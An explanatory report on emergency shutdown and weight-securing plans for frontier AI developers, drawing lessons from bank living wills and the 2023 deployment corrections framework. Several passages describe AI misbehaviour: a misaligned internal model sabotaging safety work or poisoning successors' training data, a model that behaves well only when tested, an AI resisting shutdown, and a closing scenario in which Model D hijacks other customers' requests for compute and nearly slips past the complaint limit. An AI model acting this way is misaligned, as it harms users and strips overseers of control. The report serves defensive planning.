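# Orderly shutdown, rollback and weight-securing plans for frontier AI developers

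## What a shutdown plan for an AI developer has to cover

A shutdown plan sets out in advance how an AI developer would stop, restrict, take back or give up control of its most capable models in an emergency. It concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The idea comes from banking, where regulators require large banks to write resolution plans, usually called living wills, that explain how each bank could fail without causing others to fail.

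An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, and copies of that file can exist in many places at once. A company can cut off every customer and still have the model running internally, on a partner's machines or in the hands of a thief. The contents of a shutdown plan therefore depend on how the file is created and where copies of it go.

### Training runs and checkpoints

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, the network processes a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly when the network gets something wrong. The resulting strengths are the model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of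 millions of dollars by early 2026. The weights are the product of that spending, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

A training run is the long computation that produces or improves the weights. It can last months on thousands of chips, and at that scale hardware fails repeatedly. According to *Checkmate* (2025), Meta reported 419 failures while training its Llama 3 405B model on about 16,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Developers therefore save the state of a run at regular intervals, in copies called checkpoints, and resume from the latest one after a crash. A conventional checkpoint holds the entire model and what *LayerCheck* (2026) calls the optimizer state, a running record that the training algorithm needs to continue where it left off. With a save every half-hour, a failure on Meta's cluster meant repeating an average of 15 minutes of work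 on every chip, or about 4,096 GPU-hours in total.

Engineers have a standard formula for how often to save a checkpoint, which balances the time spent saving against the work lost in a failure. If one save takes a time δ and failures come on average a time M apart, the interval that wastes the least time is T = √(2δM). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of training on 504 GPUs, uses 56.2 hours for M. If a save took one minute, the formula would suggest a checkpoint about every 1.4 hours. The actual interval in one phase of that work was 2.2 hours. For Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, the developers chose 48 minutes, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025).

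These checkpoint intervals are meant to guard against hardware failures, but they also affect how much work is lost when a developer halts a run on purpose. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that unexpected failures could erase two to three hours of progress, while operators who stopped a run shortly after a checkpoint lost three to six minutes. The cluster was small by frontier standards, but the result should carry over to larger ones because the time lost depends on when the run stops, not on the number of chips. A planned halt therefore destroys almost no work, and a company deciding whether to halt would mostly be weighing the expense of idle machines and the ground lost to competitors.

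After a halt, the developer can also return to an earlier checkpoint if it kept one. Efficient checkpointing methods can make this harder. The *LayerCheck* system saves only some of the model's layers at most checkpoints and, after a crash, assembles a whole model from layers saved at different times. This works for restarting, but a developer that wanted to restore the model exactly as it was before a dangerous behaviour appeared would need complete snapshots from earlier dates, and would have to decide in advance to keep them.

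Every complete checkpoint is also a copy of the weights. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping small checkpoints, which record only changes, in the memory of a machine and its neighbours, and moving full ones to remote storage. This speeds up recovery but gives a security team more places to search.

### Customers, staff and copies

Running a finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference. Customers normally reach the model through an app or through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to the developer's computers and get results back. They never receive the weights. The developer rarely runs the model on just one machine, or even one kind of machine. Anthropic serves its Claude models on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, according to an InfoQ (2025) report on several faults that summer. One fault, in the software that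 prepares a model for Google's chips, affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Evidently, a model can go wrong on one kind of hardware because of that hardware's software, even when the weights are fine. An order to take the model down also has to reach every platform that runs it.

The developer's own staff use the models too, often before anyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will use their most advanced future systems internally first, and reports that governance of this use appears to be absent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that carries out privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. The definition includes models that are also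 on sale, which matters for a shutdown plan because a model the company withdraws from the public may also be writing its code. The paper also cites Anthropic's statement that its staff used the Mythos model widely late in its development.

The research organisation RAND (2024) lists five settings in which a developer has to protect a model's weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public API, and installations where another organisation runs the model on its own premises. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) likewise urges developers to take care over partners that hold weights. Frontier weights take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block. But a thief can still take them from a less secure copy, however well the company guards the rest, so RAND's advice includes gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored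 systems.

Nobody can recall model weights once they leak. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Weights that a developer publishes on purpose cannot be recalled either, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so most of what a shutdown plan could achieve for an open-weight model has to happen before release.

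### What might happen, and what a developer can do

Emergencies can start at different points, including during training, when a model may develop a dangerous capability. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy specifying which capabilities require which safeguards. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). As of December 2025, eight of the twelve included conditions for halting development, and nine for halting deployment. OpenAI's policy, for example, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it.

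A released model may cause harm that testing missed. It may also become more dangerous as users connect it to new tools or find better ways of prompting it. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. Neither had been around long enough for anyone to rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw a model once other businesses have built on it.

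A model may act against its instructions even when only the developer is using it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research could manipulate safety work, insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the training data of its successors. If it poisoned that data, stopping it would not remove the damage from the next model.

If someone steals the weights, nothing the developer does to its own service affects the stolen copy. To run the model, the thief needs little more than computing power and knowledge of the model's structure, and RAND notes that the thief may be able to work out the structure from the weights. The developer can still close the route the thief used, protect what remains and warn others who may be at risk.

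A government order makes at least part of the decision for the company, and it may be narrow. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority, while users elsewhere kept their access. A developer that can only switch a model on or off worldwide would struggle to obey such an order.

Insolvency differs from other reasons for a shutdown because there may be nothing wrong with the model. The company can no longer pay for computers and security staff, but the weights are still valuable and creditors have good reason to want them sold. The plan therefore has to cover who guards the weights in the meantime and who decides which buyers are allowed.

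A developer can respond to these events with six basic actions. Three of them are restricting a released model, rolling it back and withdrawing it. O'Brien and colleagues call such measures "deployment corrections", which range from blocking a single user to full shutdown.

| Action | What the developer does | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stops a training run, preferably just after a checkpoint | Models already in service, and every saved checkpoint |
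| Restrict | Limits who may use a released model, how much, or for what | Remaining users, internal use and the weights |
| Roll back | Replaces the model in service with an earlier version | The newer weights, and any fault the two versions share |
| Withdraw | Ends all customer access, for a time or for good | Internal use and the weights |
| Secure | Reduces the copies of the weights and the number of people who can reach them | Copies already outside the company's control |
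| Hand over | Passes control of weights, computers and decisions to someone else | Any danger in the model itself |

Plans are likely to go wrong in the right-hand column. Suppose a developer's model serves customers and also works inside the company, writing code and preparing training data for its successor. On a Friday evening, staff confirm that users can get the model to plan attacks on water-treatment plants. The company withdraws it from customers within the hour, and to outsiders the emergency appears to be over. But nobody has shut down the internal copies, which go on changing code and data all weekend. On Monday, no one can say which changes to trust. The original weights are also still in place, and an engineer investigating the fault has copied them to a research server with weaker protection.

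If the security team had instead begun by revoking the keys that decrypt the weights and restarting the machines, the model would have stopped everywhere at once, including at the hospital, which had nothing to switch to. The engineers would also have had no working model to examine. A sensible order, though hard to improvise on a Friday evening, might be to move the hospital to another system first, then cut off customers and internal agents together, and then lock down the weights while keeping one well-guarded copy for the investigation.

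### Seven questions

Bank plans, company policies, statutes and hurried responses to real incidents are very different, but asking the same seven questions about each makes them comparable.

1. What triggers action? A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that sets a step of the plan in motion. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that developers prepare by announcing how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what threshold they will apply. Without a threshold, people will argue about whether to act during the emergency itself. If it is too sensitive, the company pulls a model for no reason, or staff get used to ignoring alarms.

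2. Who decides? Some steps may have to run automatically because people are too slow. For the rest, O'Brien and colleagues want the plan to name who has authority, including who takes over when senior people are out of reach. In some cases the decision belongs to a regulator, a court or a board of directors.

3. What exactly stops? "The model" could mean one product, every version of it, the internal agents that run on it, or the training run for its successor. A partner may be running a copy as well. An announcement that a company has shut something down tells an outsider little until it specifies which of these it covers.

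4. Who depends on it? Those who do need a fallback, a system or procedure to switch to, which might be an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators. The developer can itself be among the dependants. OpenAI has disclosed, as Charnock and colleagues note, that its research team used its coding system Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. A company in that position could lose part of its view of a training run by stopping the model it was worried about.

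5. What happens to the weights? The developer may leave them in place, lock them away, delete them or transfer them to someone else. Deleting every copy is the surest way to prevent later theft, but it also removes the main evidence of what went wrong and makes a mistaken shutdown permanent.

6. How does service resume? O'Brien and colleagues ask for an extremely high bar before a developer redeploys a model capable of catastrophic failure, with outside testers ideally taking part. They also point to a dull but practical obstacle: contracts that guarantee customers a minimum of uptime could push a company to bring a dangerous model back early, unless the contracts make an exception for emergencies.

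7. Who checks? Customers notice when a product disappears, but they cannot see whether internal use has ended or how many copies of the weights remain. All twelve policies that METR compared contained some provision for accountability, though these were largely statements of intent about oversight. Direct inspection can turn up more. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a member of METR's staff, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

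## Bank living wills and the failures of March 2023

Bank regulators have been working on similar questions since September 2008, when the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Once Lehman's managers saw that failure was inevitable, they estimated that an orderly wind-down might take six months with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On 14 September they learned that no support was coming, and the company filed for bankruptcy early the next morning. According to *Reappraising Dodd-Frank's Living Will Regime* (Suska, 2017), Lehman had $700 billion in assets and more than 7,000 legal entities, and the firms on the other side of its 900,000 derivatives positions could suddenly end their contracts. Most rushed to do so, then disputed who owed what. In one case Lehman claimed $484 million from a trading partner, which claimed $217 million from Lehman.

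On 16 September 2008 the government rescued the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan. Bailouts like this were deeply unpopular, and Congress wanted large financial companies to be able to fail without chaos or public money. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tried to make this possible with living wills and a new power called orderly liquidation authority.

### What a living will contains

The Act requires a large bank holding company, the parent of a bank and its sister businesses, to explain how the group could go through ordinary bankruptcy without destabilising the financial system. The requirement originally applied to companies with at least $50 billion in assets, but Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018.

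The company lists its critical operations, whose disruption would threaten US financial stability, and its core business lines, whose failure would seriously reduce its revenue, profit or value. It then identifies the legal entities they depend on. The plan also sets out who owns each entity, what it owes, which entities have guaranteed one another's debts and who holds the collateral.

The company also needs a strategy. The largest US banks have adopted one called single point of entry, in which only the parent company fails. Its subsidiaries, including the bank itself, stay open while the parent's shareholders and creditors absorb the losses. The company must estimate how much cash the group would need during this process. Its plan must work in three economic scenarios, one of them severe, and may not assume extraordinary government support.

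Living wills take a lot of work to prepare. *Too Scared to Use*, by the law professor Jeffery Zhang (2026), cites government estimates that a company's annual costs ranged from $500,000 to $105 million in the early years. The confidential versions reportedly run to tens of thousands of pages.

The Federal Reserve reviews the plans, as does the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. If the two agencies jointly find a plan "not credible", the company has to fix it. If it doesn't, they can demand more capital or restrict its growth, and after two more years they can order it to sell parts of the business. Congress never defined "credible", and neither did the agencies' 2011 rule.

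In April 2016 the FDIC and the Federal Reserve jointly rejected the plans of JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon as "not credible". Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's. Of the eight banks, only Citigroup received no such finding from either agency.

According to Suska, the agencies objected that JPMorgan had projected its cash needs for only seven days after a bankruptcy filing and had ignored the possibility that foreign governments would freeze its subsidiaries' funds. It had also not worked out how to unwind its trades if major trading partners unexpectedly refused to deal with it. In December the agencies found that Wells Fargo's revised plan was still inadequate and barred the bank from creating new international units or buying nonbank companies.

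### Orderly liquidation authority

When a failing financial company's bankruptcy would endanger the financial system, Dodd-Frank lets the government put the FDIC in charge of the company. This requires approval from two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board, two-thirds of the FDIC's board, and the Treasury Secretary, who must consult the President. Among other things, they have to consider whether the company is in or near default and whether any private alternative could prevent default.

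The FDIC would then take over the parent company and move its subsidiaries and other assets to a temporary "bridge" company. Most unsecured debts and the shareholders' claims would stay with the parent. A government fund would supply cash, and the FDIC would recover the cost by selling assets and, if necessary, charging other financial companies. This power does not cover insured banks, because the FDIC could already take those over.

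The FDIC would start from the options in the company's living will, but neither it nor a bankruptcy court has to follow them. By 2026 nobody had used orderly liquidation authority.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and served mainly technology companies. More than 90% of its deposits were uninsured, and it held many long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of securities (FDIC, 2024). Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and on Friday California's banking regulator closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

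By Sunday Signature Bank in New York had also failed, and customers of similar banks were wondering whether theirs would be next. That evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they would use an emergency power called the systemic risk exception to protect every depositor at both banks, including the uninsured. The Federal Reserve also began offering one-year loans to other banks, with securities as collateral.

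The FDIC moved SVB's deposits to a bridge bank and sold much of the business to First Citizens Bank later that month. SVB's failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $20 billion. Travis Hill (2025), then the FDIC's acting chairman, says in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* that customers kept withdrawing deposits after the bridge banks opened. He also says the FDIC took on $273 billion in Federal Reserve loans to SVB, Signature and First Republic, which failed that spring.

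SVB filed its first resolution plan in 2022. It proposed selling the bank whole or in parts, and SVB expected that the FDIC could do this in an orderly way. SVB filed the plan under an FDIC rule for individual banks, which Hill explains is separate from the Dodd-Frank requirement and focuses on how the agency would take over and sell a bank. With $209 billion in assets, the company was below the Dodd-Frank threshold. Zhang calls the plan a living will and treats SVB as a case in which regulators ignored one, but it was not a Dodd-Frank living will.

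The FDIC also ended up doing something close to what the plan proposed, since it sold most of the bank to a competitor. It added a guarantee for uninsured depositors, meant to stop runs at other banks, a problem that a plan for selling SVB could hardly have dealt with.

The planning was thin even as a guide to a sale. Signature had not filed a plan because its first was not due until June, according to Dodd Frank Update. The FDIC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had also been ill-prepared, with weaknesses in planning, training and exercises, ABA Banking Journal reported. Martin Gruenberg, who chaired the FDIC at the time, suggested that a robust plan, a buffer of unsecured debt and more capital might have led to a different outcome, according to American Banker.

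### Credit Suisse

The Swiss authorities were much better prepared. In 2022 their regulator, FINMA, described Credit Suisse's emergency plans as "effective and ready to implement". That October customers withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day (a franc was worth about $1.08 the following March). FINMA then worked through the plan with regulators abroad, had the bank valued twice and drafted the legal orders, according to *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. By March 2023 FINMA could carry out the plan on five days' notice.

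After SVB failed, withdrawals from Credit Suisse accelerated again. By Sunday 19 March, FINMA considered the bank no longer viable because it was running out of cash, although its capital was still above the required level. The plan would have wiped out the shareholders, converted more than 50 billion francs of debt into new shares and replaced the management. The bank would then have reopened on Monday with capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, a very comfortable level.

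Instead, the government arranged for UBS, the other big Swiss bank, to buy Credit Suisse. Shareholders received 3 billion francs in UBS shares, while holders of one class of bonds lost about 16 billion. The government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had absorbed the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered up to 200 billion in loans. An emergency decree denied both banks' shareholders a vote on the deal. In August 2023, UBS gave up the government guarantee. Credit Suisse had by then repaid the state-backed loans.

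The Swiss authorities preferred the merger because it offered immediate certainty. Nobody knew how bond markets would react to the prepared plan, or whether customers would trust a recapitalised Credit Suisse. Staff at the US securities regulator had also warned that converting the debt could run into difficulties under American law.

### Were the plans worth writing?

Zhang argues that living wills and orderly liquidation are flawed both in substance and in how regulators would have to use them. They deal with one company at a time, but a panic spreads because people lose confidence in many companies at once. Zhang points out that the measures that worked in 1933, 2008 and 2023, such as deposit insurance or emergency lending to many banks, supported the system as a whole.

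Some failures do concern a single company, and the tools might work in those cases. But officials have to decide within days, often before they can tell which kind of failure they face. They know that a mistake could cause a recession, and wealthy depositors are calling for a rescue. Under that pressure, Zhang argues, they will choose a bailout that has worked before over an untried procedure.

Credit Suisse is better evidence for this than SVB, because its problems were largely specific to the bank and the authorities chose another option even though the plan was ready. Zhang's older examples of successful intervention in a single company are less convincing. In 1984 the government stopped the run on Continental Illinois by promising to protect all its depositors and creditors, and in 1998 a group of financial firms rescued the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Both show that targeted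 help can work, but not that regulators can impose losses on creditors without causing a panic.

Zhang proposes that regulators practise using the tools when less is at stake. Congress could lower the threshold to, say, $25 billion, which would bring in at least 85 bank holding companies. The Federal Reserve became faster at emergency lending with experience. It took nine months to set up six lending programmes in the 2008 crisis, but launched thirteen in two months during the pandemic.

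Suska had conceded in 2017 that living wills would not end bailouts, but defended them as useful before a crisis. Writing them forces banks to give regulators information that the regulators might not have known to ask for, and that they could use to tailor rules to each bank. Executives who must imagine their company's failure may also become less overconfident. An approved plan also gives the public something to compare with what officials eventually do. Suska suggests requiring the government to explain any departure from a plan it has endorsed.

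Zhang doubts that these benefits amount to much, since a bank's tenth plan takes far less work than its first and regulators have now shown that they may ignore it. This is a good argument against the idea that the work of writing living wills discourages complexity, but a weaker one against their value as a source of information. A bank changes over ten years, so an accurate account of who owns what is still useful in the tenth year.

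The Financial Stability Board partly supports this view. Its review found that years of work on Credit Suisse's legal structure, valuation and cash reporting had helped the Swiss authorities, even though they chose the merger. FINMA said it would have carried out the plan if the merger talks had failed. The board concluded that the international framework was sound because it had given the Swiss a workable alternative. However, the board was judging standards it had written, and nobody knows how markets would have reacted to the plan that Monday.

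### Rule changes from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the FDIC tightened its separate rule for individual banks, requiring full plans from those with at least $100 billion in assets and shorter filings from those with $50 billion to $100 billion. But in April 2025 it told banks that they no longer had to write at length about hypothetical failures or build their plans around a bridge bank, and it dropped the test of whether a plan was credible. Hill wants banks to show that they can do what a sale would require, such as quickly opening an online data room for potential buyers. Being able to produce an accurate list of key employees on the day the bank fails is more useful than having a list in an old plan.

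In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to cut the information required in these filings by more than half, raise the asset threshold and allow more time between plans (Seay, 2026). According to KPMG, the FDIC has excused all the banks concerned from filing in October 2026 and in 2027. The law firm Freshfields notes that the proposal would not change the Dodd-Frank living wills.

Reviews of those living wills have become much more favourable. In May 2026 the agencies reported no shortcomings or deficiencies in the plans of the eight largest US banks or of 56 foreign ones (FDIC, *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters*, 2026). In September they questioned whether American Express's plan was feasible but did not formally find it deficient (Sanneh, *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*, 2026). Since most of each plan is confidential, outsiders can't easily tell whether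 the plans have improved since 2016 or the reviewers have become more lenient.

### What carries over to AI developers

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, looks for AI counterparts to six tools of bank regulation. The counterpart to living wills is "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans", in which developers would commit in advance to ways of safely interrupting or retiring dangerous models. Like Suska, Mehta expects the planning to reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. The paper lists only partial precedents, mainly early company promises to pause, and does not identify or provide a complete living will for any AI developer. The proposal's closest equivalent is a set of playbooks for outside teams that would respond to incidents.

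Mehta does offer a way to judge which models call for the most precautions. The measure, called effective compute-at-risk, is a rough estimate of how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used in training. A runs from 0 to 1 and compares the model's autonomy with that of the most autonomous system in the industry. R does the same for the model's reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. Suppose a developer gives a research model access to its main code base, and R rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The score rises fivefold even though the weights have not changed. A shutdown plan would also need updating, because the model could now disrupt more.

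The numbers are guesses for now, and Mehta acknowledges that developers would have an incentive to game them. Credit Suisse's capital still met the requirements on the day FINMA judged the bank no longer viable, so an AI developer's plan would also need a way to act when every formal measure looks fine.

The bank regime answers the seven questions roughly as follows.

| Question | Large banks | What changes for an AI developer |
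|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | Officials judge that the company is failing or close to it | The model may be dangerous while the company is financially healthy |
| Who decides? | Regulators and, for orderly liquidation, the Treasury Secretary | The company, unless a law or contract gives someone else the power |
| What stops? | The parent company's normal existence; critical operations continue | The critical operation may be the thing that has to stop |
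| Who depends on it? | Depositors, borrowers and trading partners | Customers and the developer's own engineers |
| What happens to the assets? | They pass to a bridge company or a buyer | The weights can pass to a new owner while copies remain elsewhere |
| How does service resume? | With new capital or a new owner, ideally by Monday | After someone has found the fault and tested a repair |
| Who checks? | The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review plans in advance | Reviewers would need access to internal systems as well as documents |

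The third row matters most. Single point of entry works because a bank's daily business can be sound even when its parent is insolvent. The same approach could suit an AI company that has run out of money, since its models could stay in service while ownership changes. If the model itself is dangerous, it should not stay in service, and its users need a fallback.

The timing of a shutdown can also cause problems. In 1974 German regulators closed a small bank called Herstatt after it had received currency from other banks but before it had paid them in return, and payments stalled around the world. The FDIC usually avoids this by closing banks on a Friday. Cutting off AI agents halfway through a transfer or a database update could cause similar trouble on a smaller scale, and developers can't wait for a weekend break because AI services run all week.

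Zhang's point about panics also applies here. Mehta warns that a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, may work on several companies' models at once. A customer who switches to a rival's model could then face the same weakness. Even if the rival's model is safe, the rival may not have enough computers to serve everyone who switches on the same day. Companies writing separate plans could easily overlook both problems. Central banks can lend to a whole banking system in a panic, but Mehta notes that nothing comparable exists for a misaligned AI system that has spread.

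AI developers have an advantage over bank regulators because they can test their plans by withdrawing a real model. Regulators can run exercises, but they get real experience only when a bank fails. A developer can choose a minor model and a time when demand is low, give customers notice, move them to the fallback and withdraw the model. Staff could time each step, count the remaining copies of the weights and find out whether the people named in the plan still work at the company.

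## The deployment corrections framework of 2023

In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the first detailed proposal for taking back a released AI model. They had found very little public work on what a developer should do once a deployed model turned out to be dangerous. Their proposal borrowed heavily from cybersecurity, where companies write plans for responding to break-ins. A later bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, adopted their vocabulary.

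Companies had already withdrawn models in a hurry over faults that were embarrassing and easy to see. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in March 2016 because Twitter users had taught it to post racist messages, and Meta took down its science model Galactica in November 2022 because it made things up.

O'Brien and colleagues were more worried about dangers that are harder to spot. A deceptive model, for instance, might behave well whenever it recognises a test. Even a small change in the terms of service can be dangerous. In one of their scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, which makes autonomous agents built on its model practical. Startups sell the agents to the public, and someone soon uses them to destabilise a small country's government.

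### Five kinds of restriction

The framework divides deployment corrections into five classes, drawing on an earlier list of safety controls by Toby Shevlane and colleagues.

| What the developer restricts | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block certain people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list | Disable the account of someone designing a pathogen |
| Frequency of access | Cap the number of prompts, users, applications or calls to other software | Bring back the hourly limit on prompts that had held the agents in check |
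| Capabilities and features | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can take into account, stop customers from retraining it, limit its autonomy | Block code that looks like malware |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, offer only narrow versions, cut off web browsing and other tools | Bar the model from controlling self-driving cars |
| All access | Shut the model down | Withdraw Tay or Galactica |

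Developers can combine these measures. In the scenario with the agents, the company restores the hourly limit for most customers but exempts approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services. Google used a feature restriction in February 2024, when it paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after a problem with the images' content, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The rest of Gemini could stay in service.

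Some of the measures are weaker than they sound. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this usually steers the model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them. A ban on certain uses only works if the developer knows what its users are doing, and it may not know who they are, because many people reach a model through another company's app.

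Shutdown comes in four forms. Full market removal withdraws the model, and sometimes earlier versions, from all customers. Powering off disconnects the part of a data centre that hosts the model. This stops everything on those machines, including internal work, though copies elsewhere keep running. Decommissioning destroys the model and the data or equipment associated with it. A moratorium forbids the company to release the model again until independent reviewers approve. It doesn't shut down a running model by itself, so the company would combine it with one of the other three.

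### From preparation to recovery

The framework has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Responding to an incident involves engineers, lawyers, product managers and press officers, so O'Brien and colleagues want one team to be responsible for the whole process. They suggest a security operations centre, a group that typically watches for attacks around the clock.

During preparation, the team works out what could go wrong and chooses a trigger for each danger. Suppose the company fears that its model could help amateurs make biological weapons. The trigger might be evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism by similar methods. Including the harmless organism gives the company a chance to act before anyone has designed a weapon. Once the trigger is met, the team calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to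 safety-critical users and moves everyone else to the previous generation.

Some triggers have to work automatically. A filter must block instructions for making a pathogen before they reach the user, because any later response would come too late. Attempts to copy the weights out of the company must be blocked automatically for the same reason. People still need the power to act when no threshold has been crossed, since nobody will foresee every danger. They may also have good reasons to wait. Security teams, for example, sometimes let an intruder continue for a while so they can identify them and learn how to keep them out.

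Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes the distinction differently, according to whether an AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. Automatic circuit breakers suit accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for humans to follow, because breaking the connection between the agents ends the problem. An AI system that resists can adapt to each measure, so Gruetzemacher prefers a planned series of escalating steps authorised by people. The two approaches are compatible if the automatic step comes first and gives people time to act.

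O'Brien and colleagues don't specify how a company should divide authority, though they like Toyota's system, in which any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), is more specific. In its sample plan, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry out the order, lawyers give advice and the communications staff are kept informed. Getting the legal advice in advance would help, since a lawyer who needs a few hours to think could delay the whole response.

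Preparation also includes fallbacks for customers who would lose access to the model, although the developer might instead keep some of them connected through an approved list. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require a fallback where safety is at stake, and to allow the developer to restrict the model. Without that permission, a developer trying to prevent a possible catastrophe would have to weigh it against the certainty of being sued. If a customer's fallback fails, however, the contract protects only the developer. For some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues think it may be wiser to limit the role of AI from the start than to rely on a fallback.

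*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes the stricter rule that nobody may deploy a model in a way that makes it unsafe to roll back or shut down. If such a dependency develops anyway, the model must stop safety-relevant work until someone fixes the dependency. Customers would have to keep a working backup for as long as they used the model, which would be expensive. The rule would also keep the model from becoming a little harder to withdraw with each new customer.

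The team monitors for triggers by retesting the model after updates, scanning prompts and answers, and following news stories and reports from outside researchers. It then sorts alerts into real incidents, harmless events such as an authorised security test, and false alarms. Serious cases go to the head of the operations centre and then to the chief information security officer.

In the execution stage, the developer alerts the authorities and other companies that may have the same problem, and judges how severe it is. The team tries to contain the damage before fixing the cause. Disabling one account may contain a case of misuse, but not if the user has already sent a pathogen design to others. Even then, the developer should repair the model to stop other users from misusing it in the same way. Meanwhile, it helps safety-critical customers switch to their fallbacks before helping other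 customers.

Recovery includes testing the repair, compensating customers where appropriate and finding out why the company missed the danger. O'Brien and colleagues suggest inviting auditors, or even competitors, to review the incident. In *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, Xiyue (2026) proposes involving outsiders much earlier. An independent evaluator would examine the evidence within the first day, because the developer has the quickest access to it and strong commercial reasons to settle on a comfortable explanation. Officials would then decide what trade-offs society should accept. Xiyue presents this as an early-stage proposal, and it depends on finding evaluators who can start work at a few hours' notice.

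The four stages come from a 2012 cybersecurity guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April 2025, NIST replaced it with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain there that incidents used to be fairly rare and were usually over in a day or two, so a separate team could deal with one, study it afterwards and prepare for the next. Now incidents are frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so they recommend sharing lessons as soon as someone learns them. An AI developer following this advice would warn its competitors about a new jailbreak while still working on its own fix.

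### An emergency shutdown at five in the morning

The most demanding of the paper's three scenarios concerns Model D, a general-purpose model with internet access that a company released a week ago. A user asks it to develop a universal antiviral. To get more computing power, one running copy of the model hacks into the channel that carries other customers' requests to other copies. It replaces those requests with pieces of its own project and reads the answers.

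Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of requests get irrelevant answers, and over the next hour the share rises to 30%. When users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off access for almost everyone. A few essential customers stay connected, and about 15% of their requests still go wrong.

The night team notices that the stray answers all concern biology. Several customers confirm that they never asked about it, and by 5 a.m. the team concludes that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive and the chief information security officer are asleep. The team's leader checks the playbook, decides an emergency shutdown is justified without their approval, and alerts the government and the companies that supply the computers.

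The team later discovers that the hacker was Model D. The company then shuts the model down entirely and cancels plans to train it further. It also keeps earlier models offline until it can find out whether they might do the same.

Putting the seven questions to this scenario gives a list of what the company would need to have ready.

| Question | What has to be in place before that night |
|---|---|
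| What triggers action? | A complaint limit that closes access automatically |
| Who decides? | Written authority for the night team to act alone |
| What stops? | A list of every place Model D runs, and a way to stop it that the model can't interfere with |
| Who depends on it? | A current list of essential customers, with backups that don't use the company's models |
| What happens to the weights? | A secure place to keep a copy for investigators |
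| How does service resume? | Tests for the same behaviour in earlier models |
| Who checks? | Officials and outside experts who can be reached at night |

Even a company with all of this could run into trouble. For instance, the automatic limit only just works, because software handles most of the answers and people see only about a tenth of the irrelevant ones. If the company measures complaints as a share of all answers, and ordinary complaints are negligible, they can't exceed 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% in the first hour. They reach the 3% limit only when the fault has spread to 30% of requests and everyone who sees an irrelevant answer reports it. If only half of them do, complaints never reach the limit. Counting complaints as a share of the answers people see would be better, because it could raise the figure to about 15% in the first hour.

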